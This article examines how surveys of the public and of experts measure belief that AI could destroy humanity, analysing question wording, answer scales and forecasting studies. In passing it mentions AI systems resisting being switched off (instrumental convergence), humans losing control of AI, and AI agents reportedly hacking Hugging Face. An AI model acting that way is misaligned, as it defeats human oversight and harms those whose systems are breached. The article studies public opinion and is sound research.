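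Her last reason concerns people who have thought about the subject for a long time and have presumably come across other rare events. If such examples permanently lowered estimates, theirs should be lower, but the respondents who had thought most about how such machines would affect society gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others'. However, people who find a danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it, which would raise that group's average and could hide a drop caused by the examples. People may also read about AI for years without comparing it with lightning, and those who discuss P(doom) nearly always do so in percentages.

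### What do "likely" and "unlikely" mean?

Surveys can avoid numbers by offering words, but people disagree widely about what the words mean. In 1961 US military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general responsible for the phrase, meant about 30%, and Kennedy went ahead. Gray later came to believe his vague language contributed to the blunder, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they jointly wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

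The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues had people read sentences from the reports and state the probability they thought the writers intended. In 2009 they reported that readers gave probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had its definitions. Readers' answers also varied greatly, partly according to what they already believed about climate change. Budescu's team later found the same shift towards 50% in samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages.

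Printing the numerical range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions and to each other. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) also found that those who saw numbers, alone or with words, matched the intended meanings better than those who saw words alone, and were less likely to answer fifty-fifty.

Marcus Williams gave 70% for something he had called "very likely", but the IPCC's definitions class 70% as only "likely". The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 10%, so it fits both 2% and 1 in 30 million. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey could have ticked "very unlikely" both times without contradicting themselves. Perhaps many of them believed only that the event was very unlikely, and the answer format determined the specific number they gave.

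## What do members of the public mean when they say AI could destroy humanity?

Most opinion polls don't ask for a probability. They offer a few phrases, such as "moderate risk" or "somewhat concerned", and the pollster adds up the responses for several of them to get a headline figure. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a mid-September 2026 Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The first figure is about likelihood, the second about the size of a risk and the third about concern, so the increase from 53% to 73% doesn't by itself show a rise in alarm.

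### How Politico got to 63%

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning less than a week before the survey. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (2026) gives the full set of answers in Russian.

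| Answer about AI destroying humanity | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% |
| Very small risk | 15% | 78% |
| No risk | 7% | 85% |
| Did not know or did not answer | 15% | 100% |

Politico counted everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk and reported that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". But someone who sees a very small risk also thinks that AI could destroy humanity, so on a literal reading the figure should be 78%. Counting only people who saw at least a "significant" risk would have given a minority of 37%, an equally correct count of the same answers.

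Other outlets altered the result further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported a rating of risk as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has an accurate headline, but the line below it says that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". Only 26% chose that answer, and the rest of the 63% chose a stronger one.

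"Moderate risk" is also hard to turn into a probability, because people judge a risk partly by how bad the outcome would be. A passenger would call a 1% chance of a plane crash enormous and a 1% chance of rain negligible. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity could reasonably tick "significant", "moderate" or "very small".

Republican and Democratic voters differed mainly in how often they chose the label "significant". The Blaze reports that 17% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats chose it, while 17% of each party chose "almost certain" and 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats chose "moderate". Democrats may think the danger more probable, or they may be more likely to call the same probability significant.

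### What does "concerned" measure?

Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

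A respondent can be concerned about extinction without expecting it. The question is about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and a threat may not be carried out. Concern also depends on the stakes. A parent might put the risk at 1% and be very concerned for their children, while a fatalist might put it at 30% and not be concerned at all.

Roser restates the result as 73% of Americans believing there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The poll asked about concern, though, and 73% is probably too low as a measure of belief. Many of the 14% who were "not so concerned" presumably think there is some risk, but not one worth much thought. In Politico's poll, 85% of respondents gave an answer and 78% saw at least a very small risk, which is 92% of those who answered.

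The ten-point gap between the Politico and Quinnipiac polls may reflect a difference in how many people were undecided more than a difference in alarm. In Politico's poll, 15% gave no answer, compared with about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Excluding those people, Politico's share becomes 74% (63 ÷ 85) and Quinnipiac's also rounds to 74% (73 ÷ 98). The match may be a coincidence, since the questions differ, but it makes the gap poor evidence that opinion changed during September.

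Roser noticed something similar in polls about AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37% chose a middle answer between "more concerned than excited" and "more excited than concerned", which left only 9% on the positive side. The positive share differed widely between two Ipsos polls. In September, 11% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a positive effect on society and 39% said a negative one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society. Almost everyone picked a side, and 42% called it good.

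Four polling results that autumn were 73%, in response to four different questions. One was Quinnipiac's, and only that question mentioned human survival. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports two more from the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society and 73% thought safe development more important for the United States than staying ahead of other countries. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. The summary "73% of Americans are worried about AI" could therefore refer to any of the four.

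### Rogue machines or dangerous people?

Some respondents who said that AI could threaten humanity may have been thinking of human attackers. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also reports more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI models acting on their own, though most respondents worried about both.

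Given the answers to these questions, the 73% can't safely be treated as the share of Americans who fear losing control of AI. But the questions were about harm, which doesn't have to mean extinction, so the answers don't divide the 73% neatly into two groups.

### Likelihood and priority

Questions about likelihood also give very different results. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is about half of the 53% in the Yahoo and YouGov poll. The Argument surveyed registered voters and Yahoo surveyed adults, but the questions probably explain more of the difference. Someone who merely thinks an outcome is possible can easily answer "somewhat likely". "Destroy humanity" may also include a collapse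 of civilisation without extinction.

The October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos used a stricter test. Of 2,545 adults, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The same people rated other dangers on the same scale, and 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Extinction ranked lowest of the risks the article lists.

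| Poll | What respondents judged | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction from AI | Likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern about a threat to survival | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |
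| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of extinction from AI | High | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Most important issues | AI among the top two | 6% |

Much of the spread comes from how many of the weaker answers each pollster counted. If we count only "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll (38%) and only "significant" or "almost certain" in Politico's (37%), both results are close to the 33% in the ABC poll.

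The last row of the table shows that believing in the danger has little effect on people's political priorities. The Argument found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so there may be no difference between the groups.

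The claim in The Argument's title that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter has only two choices, and someone who can't pay the rent may rank the cost of living first while still caring about AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. That is plausible, but perhaps many people who tick "likely" don't hold the belief firmly enough to act on it.

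### Rethink Priorities' polls of 2023

The research group Rethink Priorities found the same pattern three years earlier, in an April 2023 survey of about 2,400 US adults, weighted to match the population. It estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A poll that gives no deadline, such as Politico's with its "one day" wording, cannot measure this difference.

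Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's effects on society, and an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. When a telephone interviewer asks about a threat to human survival, the respondent thinks about it for a few seconds, and the answer may describe how they feel at that moment. Daily worry is closer to what most people mean when they say something bothers them.

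In June 2023 Rethink Priorities polled adults on a one-sentence statement that many AI scientists and executives had just signed. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of opponents, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Only 23% of opponents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of those thought AI was dangerous in other ways. About 9% trusted people to keep AI under control. Others thought AI was not a threat yet but might become one.

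Those who rejected the idea of extinction were therefore only about 6% of the whole sample (23% of 26%). Counting everyone who disagreed as a sceptic about extinction would overstate the number of sceptics about fourfold. It would be equally wrong to assume that everyone who agreed expects extinction, because a person can support guarding against an event they consider very improbable. Agreeing was also easy, because the statement put AI alongside other priorities and nobody had to give one up, whereas The Argument made voters choose two.

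### What do people name without a prompt?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asks members of the public an open question about what could cause human extinction, and counts how many mention AI. About 7% of Americans did so in its early surveys, and 24% did in a later one. Even if each survey had only 300 respondents, chance would almost never produce an increase that large.

Counting the people who name AI measures awareness. A person who names AI has heard of the idea and remembers it when asked about extinction, but may consider it very unlikely. As with University College London's open question to AI researchers, people who leave a danger out may still take it seriously. The count also depends on whether coders treat answers such as "robots" or "technology" as references to AI.

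The share of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll was about three times the share who named AI in the Observatory's later survey. Some of the difference may come from people who formed an opinion only when they saw the question, as some of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys probably did. The Observatory's question also prompts respondents, since it brings up extinction and leaves only the cause open. Fewer people might mention extinction if the question were what worried them about AI, as in the London survey.

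### Do human-like descriptions of AI change people's views?

If people form opinions partly on the spot, those opinions might be affected by how they have heard AI described. News stories often describe AI systems as thinking, wanting or deciding, and critics suspect that such language makes AI seem more capable and more frightening. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with American volunteers with no background in computer science.

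Between January and May 2026, the researchers randomly assigned people to read one of five packets, each seven or eight pages long, and asked them about AI before and after. Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained the systems that recommend films and products. In each pair, one packet described the systems in human terms and the other conveyed the same content without them. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet contained real articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people, 97 of them in the group that read the warnings.

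They compared the groups with Bayes factors. If H₀ is the hypothesis that human-like wording has no effect and H₁ the hypothesis that it has some effect, then

BF₀₁ = P(data | H₀) / P(data | H₁).

A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one. Hou and colleagues treated values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong. The table shows three of their 13 measures, with average changes on a five-point scale. The differences combine the results for both technologies.

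| Measure | Change after human-like wording | Change after plain wording | Difference | BF₀₁ | Change after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | +0.03 | 7.1 | −0.14 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.03 | 8.0 | −0.32 |
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.03 | 8.2 | −0.40 |

Across both technologies, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence of no effect. The other, about whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive. For language models alone, only seven measures favoured no effect. Readers of the human-like version were 0.12 points more inclined to think humans may lose control, but the Bayes factor of 1.9 is too weak to show whether that difference is real.

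The large falls in the first row come from a change in the statements people rated rather than from what they read. Before reading the packets, people rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who read the warnings, by about 0.4 points less than the average for the other four groups. This suggests that the warnings made loss of control seem more likely. Hou and colleagues classed that result as inconclusive because they compared the group only with its own earlier answers. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, and the answers to it gave overwhelming evidence that the warnings changed people's views.

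The experiment measured effects within one sitting, so years of reading about machines that "want" things might still have an effect. Hou and colleagues also did not ask about extinction. Their results make it less likely that a few human-like verbs in a news story or poll question could produce majorities like Politico's, but the findings about the warnings make it plausible that a week of news about extinction could raise those majorities. Some shifts in opinion also last. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

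### What probability does a majority imply?

Quinnipiac's headline figure would be 73% whether all the concerned people in its poll put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 60%, so we can infer very little from it about the probabilities they have in mind. Politico's scale has more steps, but we still don't know what probability respondents attach to each one. The next table shows two invented readings of its labels and the average each produces for the 85% who gave an answer.

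| Answer | Share of those who answered | Probability, first reading | Probability, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Very small risk | 18% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Moderate risk | 31% | 2% | 30% |
| Significant risk | 24% | 10% | 60% |
| Almost certain | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Median | | 2% | 30% |
| Mean | | 22% | 42% |

The median respondent chose "moderate risk", so the public's median probability is whatever that person meant by "moderate". The mean depends heavily on the people who answered "almost certain", who contribute 19 points to it on either reading. If many of them were only expressing strong alarm, the mean is too high on both readings.

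Extreme answers may also come from people who aren't taking the survey seriously. Roser left out polls of online panels that anyone can join, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the same question to people recruited at random. But careless clicking alone is unlikely to account for Politico's 17%. If 10% of respondents had picked among the six answers at random, they would have added less than two points to "almost certain".

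Rethink Priorities asked for a number in June 2023. It estimated that half of US adults would put the chance of extinction from AI above 15%, with a mean of 26%, although the most common answer was only around 1%. Those percentages are more informative than a verbal label, but they can't be taken as the public's real beliefs, because the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave much lower estimates when they answered in odds. They also seem hard to reconcile with Rethink Priorities' April poll, in which only 22% called extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. Unless opinion moved sharply in two months or people expected the danger to come after those 50 years, many Americans would give extinction a chance of more than 15% and still not call it "moderately likely".

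## Do experts and the public differ in belief or in how they read the question?

Testing whether the public fears AI more than experts do requires asking both groups the same question. Polls of the public usually ask for a label and surveys of experts for a percentage, so comparing their results partly means comparing answer formats. Two recent studies gave both groups the same items, with opposite results. In LEAP, members of the US public thought a serious AI disaster less likely than experts did, while in a German study, members of the public thought it more likely than experts did that AI would destroy humanity.

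### LEAP's ninth wave

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

LEAP also asked about a far larger catastrophe, one directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths at today's population. Some versions of the question specified how far AI would have progressed by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*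 (2026) gives the experts' answers without either assumption, and Insider.gr gives the superforecasters'.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption about progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

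The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the experts' figure for 2030 is more than 12 times higher with rapid progress.

Superforecasters thought a harm event by 2050 was more likely than experts did, but they thought a catastrophe was less likely. A catastrophe on this scale would also count as a harm event. If we treat each group's medians as one person's views, dividing the catastrophe figure by the harm event figure gives the chance that a future with a harm event by 2050 also contains a catastrophe. That chance is about 1 in 31 for experts (2% ÷ 62%) and about 1 in 80 for superforecasters. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about how far the damage from AI would go than about whether AI will do serious damage. This fits the written reasons of some forecasters, who expected earlier disasters to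 lead to protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

The institute's summary doesn't give the public's median for the catastrophe question, a figure that would help explain the 35%. If the public's median for 2050 were about 1%, its ratio to the 35% would be close to the experts' ratio, and we could conclude that the public simply expects less harm of every size. If it were 10%, the public would think AI disasters rarer than experts do but far more likely to be enormous, which would suggest the two groups had different kinds of disaster in mind.

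### Why was the public's estimate lower?

We can't directly compare the public's 35% with the polls of autumn 2026, such as Quinnipiac's, in which 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, because the 35% is a typical person's probability and the 73% is a share of people. But extinction would kill more than 50 people, so a person who answers 35% can't consistently put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 any higher than that.

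The best-supported explanation for the gap between experts and the public is that the public expects AI to advance and spread more slowly. In LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. People who expect less AI in power grids and banks should also expect it to cause fewer disasters there. This difference in belief could exist even if everyone read the question the same way.

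The public isn't always more cautious than experts about the pace of change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The public gave 2031 as the year by which this was 50% likely, experts 2032 and superforecasters 2033. All three groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. The public can therefore answer a detailed and unfamiliar question much as experts do, which makes general confusion a poor explanation for the 35%.

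Experts and the public may also have pictured different events. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters most often expected a harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Someone who reads "AI-driven event" and thinks only of machines turning on people would leave out a deadly blackout caused by faulty software and give a lower estimate. Thinking of that scenario could also make them more worried when a pollster asks about human survival. This would explain both results, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the institute's summary doesn't list the public's scenarios separately.

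Respondents may also have misjudged the threshold. Fifty deaths alone would meet it, and many airliner crashes kill more people than that. A reader who remembers mainly the $100 billion, or who thinks the event has to meet both conditions, is estimating the probability of a much rarer event.

Differences in who was surveyed and when could matter too. LEAP recruited its public group largely from people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, then weighted their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or education but not for an unusual interest in surveys. LEAP also finished this wave before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Quinnipiac ran its poll afterward. The hack can't account for all of the concern in the polls, because 53% of Americans already said in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy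 humanity.

Hedging alone can't explain the gap between the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. People who are unsure often move their answers towards 50%, so someone who shared the experts' view and hedged in this way would answer between 50% and 62%.

### A German study with the opposite result

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI would do or be like in ten years. To rate likelihood, they chose one of six points from "will not happen" to "will happen". The researchers converted these points to −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100 and averaged them.

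| Statement about AI in ten years | Experts' average likelihood rating | Public's average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| Is omniscient | −55.2 | −14.6 |
| Considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| Has a sense of responsibility | −30.2 | −40.7 |
| Can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| Destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |
| All 71 statements | +25.2 | +12.7 |

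Experts thought most of the developments more likely than the public did, but they rated the destruction of humanity 56 points less likely. Caution with the scale alone therefore doesn't explain their lower rating. Each person saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated this one, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

These ratings are not probabilities. Reading −100 as 0% and +100 as 100% would turn the experts' −76 into 12% and the public's −19.8 into 40%, but the survey never told respondents that the points stood for equal steps in probability. Someone who thinks an event has a 3% chance might choose the lowest point because 3% is close to "will not happen", or the next one up because 3% isn't zero. Those two answers are 40 points apart on the scale from −100 to +100. On the original scale from one to six, the experts averaged 1.6 and the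 public 3.0. The groups' ratings differed, but we can't infer from them what probability either group had in mind.

Other ratings of the same statement suggest that some people didn't take it literally. Participants also rated how positive or negative each development would be if it came true. One would expect nearly everyone to choose the most negative answer for AI destroying humanity. The experts averaged −80.8, but the public averaged only −43.4, about 1.4 points above the bottom of the six-point scale. The median member of the public finished the whole survey, which asked for five ratings of each of 15 statements, in 9.8 minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues had already removed the fastest respondents and those who failed an attention check, and they acknowledge that the answers reflect quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

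A rough calculation suggests that carelessness could explain only a small part of the gap between the public's and the experts' likelihood ratings. If careless answers average zero, as random clicks would, and everyone else gave the end of humanity the worst possible rating, then 57% of the public's ratings and 19% of the experts' were careless. If the same shares of the likelihood ratings were careless, the remaining answers would average −46 for the public and −94 for the experts. Even on this extreme assumption, the gap would shrink only from 56 points to 48.

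Hedging is a more plausible explanation in this study than in LEAP. The public's likelihood ratings varied less from statement to statement than the experts' did, and unsure people who choose the middle of the scale will raise the average for anything very unlikely. But the public did use the lower part of the scale, giving average ratings of −40.7 to AI having a sense of responsibility and −33.3 to AI deciding about our death. On average, these Germans rated AI destroying humanity within ten years as more likely than AI developing a sense of responsibility.

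When asked about the risk to themselves personally, experts rated AI destroying humanity at 30.7 and the public rated it at 42.3. Both groups gave a higher rating to AI that "knows everything about me" (74.4 and 60.8). Hardly anyone would think losing their privacy is worse than dying with the rest of humanity, so many people in both groups must have considered likelihood as well as harm when they rated "risk". A high rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean they thought the outcome would be terrible.

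The samples also limit the comparison. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so a small difference in translation could affect the results. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and the email addresses of recent authors, and most (77 of 119) were from Germany. More than half of the experts described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed rather than "expert" or "recognized authority".

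The German and American results can both be right. Perhaps the public thinks ordinary accidents are less likely than experts do and spectacular catastrophes more likely, as we might expect of people who know AI mainly from films and headlines. But the studies also differ in country, date, deadline and answer format. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 survey of college graduates doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because the graduates' estimate for extinction from AI was close to the experts' when they answered in percentages but far lower when they answered in odds.

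### Familiarity with AI safety

People who know the arguments about AI risk might read a question about it differently from people who don't. The evidence on AI comes mainly from comparisons among experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, research papers or professional experience in machine learning. Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and their agreement with nine statements, but they weren't asked for a probability.

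| Idea | What it means | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
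| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The paper's abstract describes the 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the body shows that it is the share who know the idea well or fairly well. Some of the other 79% had heard of it too.

Experts who knew AI safety concepts tended to take the risk more seriously. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 people were familiar with instrumental convergence, so the second difference could easily be due to chance.

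Field also found that respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23). Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in agreement (0.23² ≈ 0.05). He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI go on to read about it.

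The AI safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of this correlation by themselves. They made up about 9% of it, and on the five-point agreement scale they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on the statement about overstated risks. Suppose they also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4 across the sample. Agreement had a standard deviation of 1.19. Even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%, the correlation across the whole sample would be

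r = (0.09 × 0.91 × 2.5 × −1.7) / (1.4 × 1.19) ≈ −0.21.

The familiarity figures in this calculation are hypothetical, but they show how a few specialists can make knowledge and concern appear linked. Most of these specialists came from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the survey.

Field also ran an experiment, which avoids this problem. He randomly gave each participant one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and one was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The audience survey at Harvard found larger shifts among people new to the arguments, although it had no comparison group.

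Few members of the public will have heard of instrumental convergence, so if unfamiliarity makes people less concerned, the public should give lower estimates than experts. The 35% in LEAP fits this prediction, but the German ratings do not. Neither study measured whether people knew these ideas, so the effect of familiarity on the gap between experts and the public is untested.

### Earlier thought and forecasting skill

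A person may have thought a lot about where AI will lead while knowing little about AI safety. Among ESPAI's respondents, how much they had previously thought about smarter-than-human machines made little difference to their estimates of extinction or severe disempowerment. We can't assume the same of the public, because ESPAI's respondents are AI researchers, who know how the systems work even if they have never considered extinction.

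Thinking about a subject doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues note that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting in general. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that both experts and superforecasters were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public on 38 shorter-term XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The public's answers in LEAP may therefore partly reflect weaker information or less practice.

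LEAP could check this within its own sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper, includes an appendix that divides the public by accuracy. If the most accurate members of the public also answered about 62% on the harm event, the gap between experts and the public would seem to reflect skill or effort. If they stayed near 35%, the gap would need another explanation. Even the first result wouldn't show whether closer reading or greater knowledge mattered, because careful forecasters probably have both.

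### Numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Researchers have mostly tested how it affects people's judgments of health and other everyday risks. In 2001 Isaac Lipkus and colleagues reported that only about a fifth of a well-educated sample could convert a 1 in 1,000 chance into a percentage (0.1%). In 2006 Ellen Peters and colleagues asked people how dangerous a psychiatric patient was. Less numerate people thought the patient was more dangerous when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would become violent than when they read that 10% would. More numerate people gave about the same answer both times.

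Nobody seems to have compared the AI risk estimates of more and less numerate people. The college graduates' estimates dropped enormously when the format changed, as we would expect if many of them struggled with small probabilities, but the survey wasn't designed to separate numerate people from the rest.

Numeracy is also a weak explanation for the two gaps in this section. The German survey used a six-point scale between two phrases, without percentages, so respondents didn't have to calculate anything. The LEAP harm event is neither very likely nor very unlikely, and people who are uncomfortable with numbers tend to say 50%, which is higher than the public's 35%. Poor numeracy would matter much more for LEAP's catastrophe question, where experts' answers go as low as 0.08% and an answer of 1% is more than 12 times as high.

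### One word, several concepts

Experts and the public may also attach different ideas to the same words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Louis Marti, Shengyi Wu, Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd tested whether people share the same concepts of animals and politicians. They asked people which items were more alike and which features each one had, then grouped people with similar patterns of answers. They estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty measurably different concepts for even a common noun. Most people greatly overestimated how many others shared their own concept.

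If a fraction pᵢ of the population holds concept i, the chance that two randomly chosen people hold the same one is

P(same concept) = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

If ten concepts of a word are equally common, two randomly chosen people have a 10% chance of sharing the same one. If half the population holds one concept and the rest divide evenly among nine others, the chance is about 28%. Two people discussing "AI" could therefore easily mean different things without noticing, if the word's meaning varies as much as the meanings of animal names do. Marti and colleagues didn't study AI, but it seems unlikely that people agree more closely about an unfamiliar technology than about animals such as penguins.

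Differences in people's concepts would make experts' and the public's average answers differ only if some concepts were more common in one group than in the other. If both groups held the same mix of concepts, answers would vary within each group, but the averages would match.

Field's survey suggests a division of this kind among experts. Some saw future AI as a tool that people control and others as an agent that may resist control, and their answers to several statements followed from that. Their comments on the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk also referred to different dangers. One expert criticized people for thinking of rogue AI rather than slow damage to society, such as rising inequality. Another complained that people assume the warnings are only about large language models. The experts differ in both what they expect and what they mean, and the survey can't fully separate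 the two.

Forecasters are similarly divided over the phrase "caused by AI". The median expert in LEAP attributed 67% of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI assuming rapid progress, and about 30% assuming slow progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other dangers as substantial risks in their own right. One forecaster quoted by Insider.gr thought deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Two people could expect the same nuclear war, in which a general acts on bad advice from an AI system, and disagree about whether AI caused it.

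### How to tell a misreading from a disagreement

Someone who leaves deadly blackouts caused by faulty AI out of their estimate for LEAP's harm event could give the same low probability for any of three reasons. They may think such a blackout wouldn't count as an AI-driven event, which is a difference in reading. They may not have thought of it, though they would agree that it counts, which is a failure of recall. Or they may have considered it and found it very unlikely, which is a difference in belief.

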